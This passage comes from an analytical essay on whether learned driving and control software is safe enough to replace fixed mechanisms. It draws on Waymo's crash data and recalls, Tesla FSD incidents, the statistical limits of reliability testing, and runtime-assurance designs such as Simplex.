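The argument does not show that a learned driver has fewer unlisted failures. In 2018 Waymo researchers trained a network called ChauffeurNet on 30 million examples to imitate human drivers, and found that imitation alone was not enough. They also had to add artificial examples in which the car drifted out of position or was about to crash, as well as penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Some of the knowledge that programmers used to write as rules went into the training instead, where it is harder to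 read.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
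| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts. Together with the percentage reduction, that implies about 3 serious crashes instead of 58. The counts include every crash in which a moving Waymo car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because a busy city centre has more crashes per mile than a quiet suburb. They also adjust for unreported injury crashes, since the US government estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police.

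That correction raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent. The rates for serious injuries and airbags have no such correction, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are. The choice of city matters more, because Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86, while the benchmark runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles.

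Waymo makes these calculations itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the list of reports so that others can repeat the work. Carol Flannagan, a transport researcher at the University of Michigan, thought the consistency across locations strengthened the conclusions of the previous release, Waymo (2026), which used data through March. The benchmark, however, is still an average over all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones and those in old cars without automatic emergency braking, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car would be.

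The mix of crashes changed along with the total.

| Injury crashes over the same distance | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways, between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after another collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
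| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Intersection crashes make up 41 percent of the human crashes in this table and 9 percent of Waymo's, while front-to-rear crashes make up 17 percent of the human crashes and 53 percent of Waymo's. Waymo's table does not separate the cases in which its car hit another vehicle from those in which another vehicle hit it. Airbags deploy far less often in the Waymo car itself than in any vehicle involved, which suggests that other vehicles often hit the Waymo car. A driver who follows too closely can hit even a well-driven car. But sudden or unnecessary braking can also lead to such crashes, and the totals do not show how often it does.

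### What the crash totals already include

The earlier formula separates listed failures from unlisted ones, but Waymo's record makes this unnecessary. An injury counts whether or not anyone foresaw its cause, so the measured rate already includes any harm the cars' unpredictability has caused on these streets. To cancel Waymo's advantage in serious crashes, unforeseen failures would have to cause another 55 of them over the same distance, or about one every five million miles. The cars drive more than four million miles a week, so an increase of that size would show within weeks.

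The measured reduction in harm is the best available answer to the claim that unpredictability should count against a learned driver. It is much stronger evidence than a lower count of component failures, and for surface streets it clearly favours the learned driver.

A rare event that injures many people at once may be missing from the record only because it hasn't happened yet, and it takes an enormous number of miles to put a useful bound on how often such an event occurs. The comparison also leaves out freeways. And because the record combines many versions of the software, it cannot guarantee that the next version will be safe. A release in August 2025 showed how a change could introduce dangerous behaviour without adding any crashes to the totals.

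### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

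Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and this feature had caused no such trouble before. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as an obstruction to the school bus, and the older feature moved the car out of the way by driving it past the bus.

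The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and remotely installed a software fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations, but there were no collisions. In December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to go to a workshop because the fix was already installed.

Any analyst could have listed this failure mode, because state law already covers it. The trigger was much harder to foresee, because it came from two features that worked acceptably together until one of them changed. Waymo does not disclose whether the new prediction method is learned, or whether the priority of moving aside over staying stopped came from a programmer or from training. If it came from a programmer, the case resembles the Uber crash, in that a ranking of rules failed in a combination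 its programmers had not considered. The repair was easy to state. The software must no longer prioritize moving aside over staying stopped for a school bus.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, tens of millions of times a year in the United States according to surveys of bus drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before it decided on the recall. A fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered, which citations do not provide.

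The correction did not end the incidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The findings are preliminary, and the board has not yet named a probable cause. The software did stop the car, and the wrong answer came from the human who was meant to be a safeguard, but the design allowed that single answer to send the car past stop arms that were in plain view.

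In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the correction had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that, according to the regulator, most of the incidents it had identified came after the correction was complete. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) dates the query to 6 November and notes that it is not a finding. The regulator has withheld the total number of incidents, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

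The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and about 38 weeks of school passed between then and the query. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about four fifths of them would have come after the correction. If "most" means only a bare majority, the rate had fallen to roughly a quarter of its earlier level. Without the hidden total and the dates, nobody outside can tell whether the correction failed, worked partly, or removed one cause while others remained.

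### Closed lanes and flooded roads

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both.

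Waymo took its cars off freeways and decided on a recall in June. Its new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. All driverless cars had it by 29 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more incidents with closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Nobody was hurt in any of them.

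Three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day one tried to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California responded on 11 November by barring the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets too. To return to California's freeways, the company must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

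Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned the closed lanes, for which Waymo did not yet have a permanent fix. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers notes that Waymo had corrected that fault before filing.

Cones and closure signs are standard road equipment, so these failures were foreseeable in kind. By October they were also listed failures, with a recall number and a known history, yet they still happened. Similarly, circular groups of stones remained a weakness for KataGo after its developers knew about the problem and had trained against it. The comparison is limited because Waymo has not disclosed whether its repair involved retraining, new rules or both. A hand-written driving program could also fail here. Its programmers could easily forbid crossing a row of cones, but the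 program would still need perception to recognize that five scattered cones form a row.

Floods exposed a different weakness. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, in San Antonio according to The Next Web (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car therefore detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Human drivers make the same mistake, sometimes fatally. A written instruction to stop for deep water would have prevented it, if engineers had thought to apply it on faster roads. It is again undisclosed whether the decision to slow without stopping was learned or written.

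As an interim remedy, Waymo set fixed limits, using its maps and weather controls to exclude places and weather in which a faster road might flood. In May it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and flooding (SFist, 2026). Such limits reduce risk without anyone having to understand the network, but passengers lose the service when they may need it most.

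Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Human drivers misread signs too, but their brains and levels of attention differ. In a fleet with identical software, a closure that confuses one car will probably confuse the next, just as an input that causes an error in a neural network causes the same error in a spare copy. Crash rates per mile do not capture this because they treat incidents as separate. The fleet also has an advantage, because Waymo could withdraw all its cars from freeways with a single decision, which no authority can do with tired or distracted drivers.

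One investigation concerns a failure that is included in the totals. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo reported minor injuries. Human drivers also hit children in this way. The question is whether a careful person would have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA's opening summary does not attribute the collision to any part of the software.

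### Tesla before and after version 12

Tesla's switch from hand-written to learned driving software bears more directly on the argument about fixed mechanisms, but the evidence is thinner. A good comparison would test the last hand-written version and the first end-to-end version on similar cars, roads and drivers, and would classify the failures as well as count them. The safety figures that Tesla published through 2025 compared driving with its assistance systems on and off, so they did not isolate the effect of the new software. Volunteers have logged how often they had to take over from successive versions, but they choose which trips to log, and a takeover may reflect a nervous driver as much as a mistake by the car. Since the supervising driver prevents many crashes, even an accurate crash rate would describe the car and driver together.

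The kinds of failure are easier to compare than the rates. Before version 12, Tesla had programmed FSD to roll through some four-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour when no other traffic was near. In 2022 it recalled almost 54,000 cars and switched the feature off. A second recall, in 2023, covered more than 360,000 cars whose software might, for example, drive straight on from a turn-only lane. In October 2025, long after Tesla adopted end-to-end driving, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had run red lights or entered the wrong lane with FSD engaged.

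Both versions broke traffic law at intersections, so such failures are not new to learned driving. But Tesla did give up some control over behaviours such as the rolling stop. Engineers had written that behaviour down, with a speed and a list of conditions, and could remove it by disabling one feature. A network that learns from human driving can acquire the same habit without anyone choosing it, because many people roll through stop signs. To remove it, the team has to find or create examples of complete stops and accept the side effects of retraining.

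### Teslas stationary in live lanes

Two Tesla drivers died in October 2025 after their cars had stopped on a freeway. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes both cases, which the news site Electrek had matched to Tesla's reports to the regulator. On the evening of 6 October, a Model 3 was standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a truck pushed it into a second truck. Shortly after three in the morning on 31 October, a pickup hit another Model 3 from behind as it stood on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Both cars were from 2020. Tesla confirmed in both reports that a driver-assistance system was engaged and that the car's speed was zero.

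Tesla redacted the software version and the description of each crash as confidential business information. Owners of these cars can use FSD or Tesla's simpler Autopilot, so outsiders can't establish what caused the crashes or whether an end-to-end network was driving. The software might have reacted to something that wasn't there, which can happen with both learned and hand-written software. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in 2022, two years before version 12, after 354 complaints of Teslas braking for no apparent reason. Driver-assistance systems also commonly stop the car on purpose when the driver fails to respond to warnings, so the stop may have been a fixed response working as designed. A driver who has relaxed after many uneventful trips may be slow to notice the car stopping for any of these reasons.

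An unwanted stop was certainly a foreseeable kind of failure. Stopping is usually the safe state for a factory machine. On a freeway at night, it leaves a car in the path of trucks, but at the flooded road in San Antonio the car should have stopped. A fixed rule to stop when in doubt would have been dangerous on the freeway and right at the flooded road, so whoever writes the rule must also define where it applies. That supports the case for learned judgement, but it is not evidence that Tesla's software has it.

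### The European approval

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD for use with a supervising driver, under a United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems. Popa reports that the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, treating the reasoning as a commercial secret. The other member states must now decide, under EU law on approving vehicle types, whether the approval should extend across the European Union.

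Popa expected the vote in October, but it had not taken place by the start of December. By then, Tesla had renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

Because the Dutch authority's review of Tesla's system before approval is sealed, researchers, accident investigators elsewhere and the public cannot check which failures the authority considered, how it tested for them, or how much it relied on the driver to catch the rest. The review may still have been thorough, and Tesla has an understandable interest in keeping details of its software from competitors. Waymo's recall filings don't fully explain which parts of its system are learned, but they let outsiders find out that a change in prediction had sent cars past school buses.

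The secrecy also makes Tesla's system less predictable to the supervising driver, who is its main safeguard. Like the 737 MAX pilots, that driver may never have heard of a failure mode that the manufacturer has analysed, and may have only a second or two to take over.

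## How much testing can say about failures not yet seen

Waymo collected its crash record while its cars were carrying passengers, but a regulator deciding whether to let a new controller into service has only the results of earlier tests. Statisticians can use those results to set an upper limit on how often a kind of failure that never occurred in the tests would occur. The premise that testing cannot show unlisted failures to be rare enough depends on how low that limit can go.

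### What a failure-free test proves

Suppose a failure occurs at a constant average rate λ, and what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. The chance of running for *T* hours without a failure is then

P = e^(−λT).

When λT is 3, this chance is 5 percent. If the true rate were above 3/T, a failure-free test would therefore happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians express this by stating, with 95 percent confidence, that

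λ < 3 / T.

The formula works for both miles driven and demands on a protective device. It gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. It also assumes that test conditions match those in use.

Testing can confirm modest reliability targets. To show that a protective device fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, a team needs 3,000 realistic demands without a failure, and a test rig that makes one demand a minute can run them in about two days. But the learned controller in the earlier worked example had one dangerous failure per 1,000 plant-years. Showing that rate by testing alone would take 3,000 plant-years without a failure, or 100 years of running 30 identical plants.

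For critical aircraft systems, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this target requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. The target is reasonable given how much fleets fly. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even if one critical system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure from that system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

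### The classic results

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate the chance that software will keep running after a failure-free test, for an observer with no prior opinion. If the software has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand.

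In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than one per billion hours. A single copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

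They then asked whether programmers could extrapolate from the bugs already fixed. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent to below 0.1 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs. But the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program. The trend would also have to hold while the failure rate fell by a further factor of more than a hundred billion, and no experiment could confirm that it did.

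Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system fails only when two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, tested on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence predicts.

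The standard calculation for driving comes from *Driving to Safety*, which Kalra and Paddock wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2016. In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years of non-stop driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour. But real cars will have some fatal crashes, and estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 cars. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so fewer than four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

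Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, called the 400 years "just silly". With 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, covering the same distance would take 14 years. Strigini (2025) replies in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before it begins, so miles from mass operation can't be used as evidence. He compares the problem to certifying a new type of airliner. Most large types have had low accident rates, but the regulator has to know whether the new one will too.

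Even Waymo's record from large-scale operation does not set a very low limit. A kind of failure that never occurred in its 271.3 million miles may still occur up to 1.1 times per 100 million miles, almost exactly the rate at which people died on American roads in 2013. If each failure of this kind killed someone, the record would not rule out that this kind alone could cause as many deaths per mile as human drivers do.

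### Adding evidence from before the test

These calculations assume no knowledge of the car before testing. In practice, as Strigini notes, nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions. These precautions justify some confidence before testing begins, but that confidence is hard to express as a number. *Bayesian inference* starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as test results arrive. Engineers can seldom justify all of these starting probabilities, and when tests produce almost no failures, an arbitrary starting choice can determine the result.

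*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the engineer for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to the question that Kalra and Paddock asked:

1. The developers set a goal, here a car with a hundredth of the human death rate.
2. The assessor states a probability θ that the car already meets the goal.
3. Among all the sets of probabilities that agree with this statement, the method finds the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test.

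In the worst case, if the car misses its goal, its death rate is only just above the human rate *p*. A much worse car would soon have a fatal crash and give itself away. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is roughly

θ / [θ + (1 − θ) · e^(−pn)].

With θ at 90 percent, the odds against the car start at 1 to 9, and for 95 percent confidence they must fall to 1 to 19. The term e^(−pn) therefore only has to shrink to 9/19, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. With θ at 10 percent, the odds against the car start at 9 to 1, and it needs 476 million miles. The method also requires much more driving than the classical calculation once people have died. After 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20 percent below the human one, compared with 5 billion for the classical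 calculation.

The added assumption, θ, is hard to justify. One possible basis for it is the design method's record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 percent confidence would therefore take eight similar products that all met their goals. If those goals were as strict as the new one, someone would first have had to establish that each product met its goal.

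Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90 percent confidence on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. That confidence would then come largely from the fixed mechanisms around the learned policy, and removing or weakening them would undermine it. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that analyses made to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong", and that the reason is not wickedness.

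A further assumption is that the outcome of one test does not affect the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative method so that an assessor can include doubt about this assumption in the calculation.

### When the software changes

Every limit so far applies to one version of the software. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that each update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo's August 2025 release led its cars to pass stopped school buses, which shows why a regulator might reset the count to zero after an update. The table shows the effect for a fleet that drives about four million miles a week.

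| Miles on the current version without this kind of failure | Highest rate still possible, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 271.3 million | 1.1 |
| 16 million (four weeks) | 19 |
| 4 million (one week) | 75 |

If the company updated its software every week, the record could never rule out a new kind of failure that occurred about as often as American drivers reported injuries in 2013. To get back to a limit of 1.1, the company would have to leave the software unchanged for well over a year, without fixing the faults it knew about.

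Resetting the mileage count to zero is too strict if the update is small. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old version's miles should count, based on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 percent confidence that it matches human drivers on fatalities.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
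|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If there is even a 1 percent chance that the new version is worse than the old, it needs 19 million miles. At 80 percent confidence that it is no worse, it needs more than twice as many miles as the old version did. This is because the assessor began with 90 percent confidence that the old version met its goal, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. At that level of confidence, a much longer record for the old version eventually increases the miles the new one needs. The old version may then look so good that the new one could easily be worse, and the method must assume that it is.

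*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a "no worse than" assumption to a change of season, so that miles driven in autumn and winter can count towards a claim about spring and summer. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, uses the failure history of an old system to assess a new one that is thought to be better. This helps little when a learned policy replaces a relay, because the relay's long record counts only to the extent that the assessor already believes the policy is no worse, which is the point in dispute.

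Even for ordinary programs, there is often little reason to be confident that an update does no harm. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They also point out that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, so the only way to trust a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time.

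### Simulation and staged scenarios

A company can also drive miles in simulation. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulators, according to Zhao and colleagues. If simulated miles counted as much as road miles, 10 billion of them without a failure would lower the limit to 0.03 per 100 million miles.

Simulated miles count only for situations that the simulator contains and reproduces faithfully. If its programmers never modelled a cyclist carrying a ladder, another 10 billion miles would not show whether the car misjudges one. Simulation is therefore much better at measuring failures in known situations than at revealing unknown ones. A failure that it does reveal is still useful, because engineers can reproduce it on a test track.

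Staging rare events similarly reduces the miles a test needs. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles. A team that stages 1,000 such encounters without a crash has tested as many as the car would meet in 10 million miles of ordinary driving. The upper limit on the rate of such crashes is then 3/1,000 per encounter, or 30 per 100 million miles. If drivers actually cut in ten times as often, the correct limit is 300 per 100 million miles. The limit also holds only if the staged encounters vary as much as real ones do, and the tests provide no evidence about events the team did not stage. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues for a sounder statistical basis for deciding when to stop such tests, how much risk remains and how far to trust the simulator.

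### Estimating how many failures will be new

The limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles applies to each kind of failure separately. Suppose a fleet can have 100 kinds of failure, and each occurs 0.1 times per 100 million miles. After 271.3 million miles, about 24 kinds will have occurred, most of them just once. The other 76 will together occur 7.6 times per 100 million miles, about seven times the limit for a single kind. Testers can't count the unseen kinds directly, but if many of the kinds they have recorded occurred only once, that is a sign that more remain.

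The *Good–Turing estimate* turns this sign into a number. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Consider a kind of failure with rate λ. Over an exposure *T*, the chance of seeing it exactly once is λT · e^(−λT). The chance of not seeing it at all is e^(−λT), and in that case it adds λ to the rate of failures still to be discovered, so on average it adds λ · e^(−λT). The first quantity is always *T* times the last, whatever the value of λ. Adding up all the kinds gives

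rate of failures of a new kind ≈ n₁ / T,

where n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. In the example n₁ is about 21, and 21 divided by 271.3 million miles is close to the correct 7.6 per 100 million. If the log holds *N* failures in total, the overall rate is about N/T, and so

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N.

Two controllers with the same failure rate can differ in how likely their next failure is to be of a new kind. For example, two controllers might each have had 50 failures over the same period. In the first controller's log, two kinds of failure occurred once and all the others recurred, so the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is 2/50, or 4 percent. In the second's, 20 kinds occurred once, so the chance is 40 percent.

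The estimate supplies a value for *u*, the unlisted share in the formula for predictability cost. (If analysts had listed some of the one-off kinds before use, the team leaves those out of n₁.) In the earlier worked example, a learned controller with half the fixed one's failures broke even when about 14 percent of its failures were unlisted. At 4 percent, the learned controller would be safer, with 0.13 failures per 1,000 plant-years getting past the safeguards, compared with 0.20 for the fixed controller. At 40 percent, the learned controller's figure would be 0.38. But small counts make the estimate imprecise. Allowing only for chance in the number of one-off kinds, an estimate of 4 percent could mean a true share of about 0.5 to 14 percent, and an estimate of 40 percent could mean 24 to 62 percent. Even the better log only just supports the replacement, because the top of its range is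 about the break-even share.

The estimate also needs a stable system. If engineers repair each fault after it first appears, no kind of failure can recur, and n₁ stays high even when few kinds remain. An update may remove some kinds and introduce others. A stable set of conditions can be narrow. The example in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) is one software version on dry city streets by day, near intersections with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second.

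The team must also sort failures into kinds consistently. In April and May 2026, thirteen Waymo cars drove into closed lanes or past closure signs. If "entered a closure" is a single kind, it occurred thirteen times and n₁ is zero. If each different arrangement of signs and cones is its own kind, n₁ could be much higher. A manufacturer that wants a low estimate can choose broad categories, so the team should choose its categories before it opens the log. Two failures can sensibly be counted as the same kind if the same safeguard would stop both. Identical cars that make the same mistake at the same site on the same day also distort the estimate, because they add to *N* without adding to the variety of situations tested. Counting each such cluster as one failure reduces the distortion.

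Many logs lack the necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can stop a car from carrying out a planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. They show that if a log records only the number of failures and not the type of each, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use it cautiously. Recording the type takes work because, when the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to judge whether it was necessary.

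### What fixed software has besides tests

These limits also apply to conventional systems. The 3/T formula gives the same result for a relay, a hand-written program and a neural network with the same test record. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, notes that prior testing cannot establish a low enough failure rate for conventional avionics software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

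Ordinary programs contain faults too rare for any test to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They quote draft guidance for certifying airliner software, which set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could confirm that software met one. Regulators relied on good engineering practice instead.

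So the difference between fixed and learned controllers has to come from evidence other than tests. For a simple device, physics provides much of it. A valve spring that closes against twice the normal pressure will also close against normal pressure, so one test covers a range of conditions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally lacks this advantage, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of a measurable stress. They add that building an equally complicated function in hardware would not help, because it would still have design faults.

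Reading a program's code gives reviewers evidence about how it will handle inputs that nobody tested, although the MCAS and Schiaparelli failures showed that this evidence is imperfect. The National Academies committee considers it impossible to inspect a large neural network's internals for errors and gaps in coverage. Formal verification can replace inspection for some small networks.

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) calculate that a safety record alone would justify SIL 4 only after about 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years. Because few products can accumulate that many hours, they conclude that assessors must analyse the learned model itself and check that its training data represent the conditions of use. They also propose reserving part of the permitted failure rate for the model's errors. For a network that drives from camera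 images, nobody yet knows how to analyse the model and its training data with the confidence that SIL 4 requires.

The amount of this evidence a replacement needs depends on what it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini advise scepticism when a computer replaces a component in a plant that is already acceptably safe, because the computer may have to match a failure rate too low for any test to confirm. They are more open to computers that add protection, such as flight controls that guard against pilot error. In robotic surgery, they expect even a moderately reliable machine to reduce the risk, because human surgeons fail fairly often. The premise about testing is therefore strong when a learned policy replaces a well-proven relay, but much weaker for road injuries, where the human rate is high enough for a few million miles of driving to provide a fair comparison.

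## Keeping a fixed mechanism around the learned one

Engineers can add a learned policy and keep the fixed mechanism. The policy runs the machine in ordinary conditions, and a simple, separately checked mechanism overrides it near a stated limit. Such a *runtime guard* responds to the state of the machine, so its designers don't need to know why the policy might go wrong. If guards work as intended, the premise that safeguards do not reliably stop unlisted failures is false.

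### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is *Simplex*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust, and a switch selects which one is in control. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis written under Sha, says the system gains the complex controller's features while keeping the safety of the simple one.

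*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. A team has a fast program too complicated to verify and a slow one that it has proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items only through a verified routine, which cannot change, add or delete any of them. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, whether the unverified sorting is done by a program or by a person.

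A controller is harder to check, because often nobody can tell in time whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still stabilise the machine from that state, the switch allows the command, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the switch rejects it.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight control laws. The normal set is complex and optimises control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary set derives from the laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal laws, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary laws can stabilise.

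Sha's guarantee holds only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switch. The simple part must also run on time and work correctly despite every fault listed in a *fault model*. The guarantee does not cover faults outside that list.

### A guard for braking

Engineers now call Simplex and its descendants *runtime assurance*. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, count more than 200 papers on the subject since 2020, with applications including spacecraft docking and formation flight. They also describe a mistake in a popular type of switch, which intervenes only if it predicts that the machine will enter an unsafe state within a fixed time. By then, inertia and delay may prevent the trusted controller from avoiding the accident. The switch has to act at the edge of the *recoverable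 set*, the states from which the trusted controller can still keep the machine safe.

Consider a car with a learned driving policy and a guard that can apply the brakes. The car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres.

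The guard must brake at least 43.3 metres from the obstacle to stop the car in time. If it looks only one second ahead, it does not act until the obstacle is 20 metres away, and the car hits the obstacle at 16.7 metres per second.

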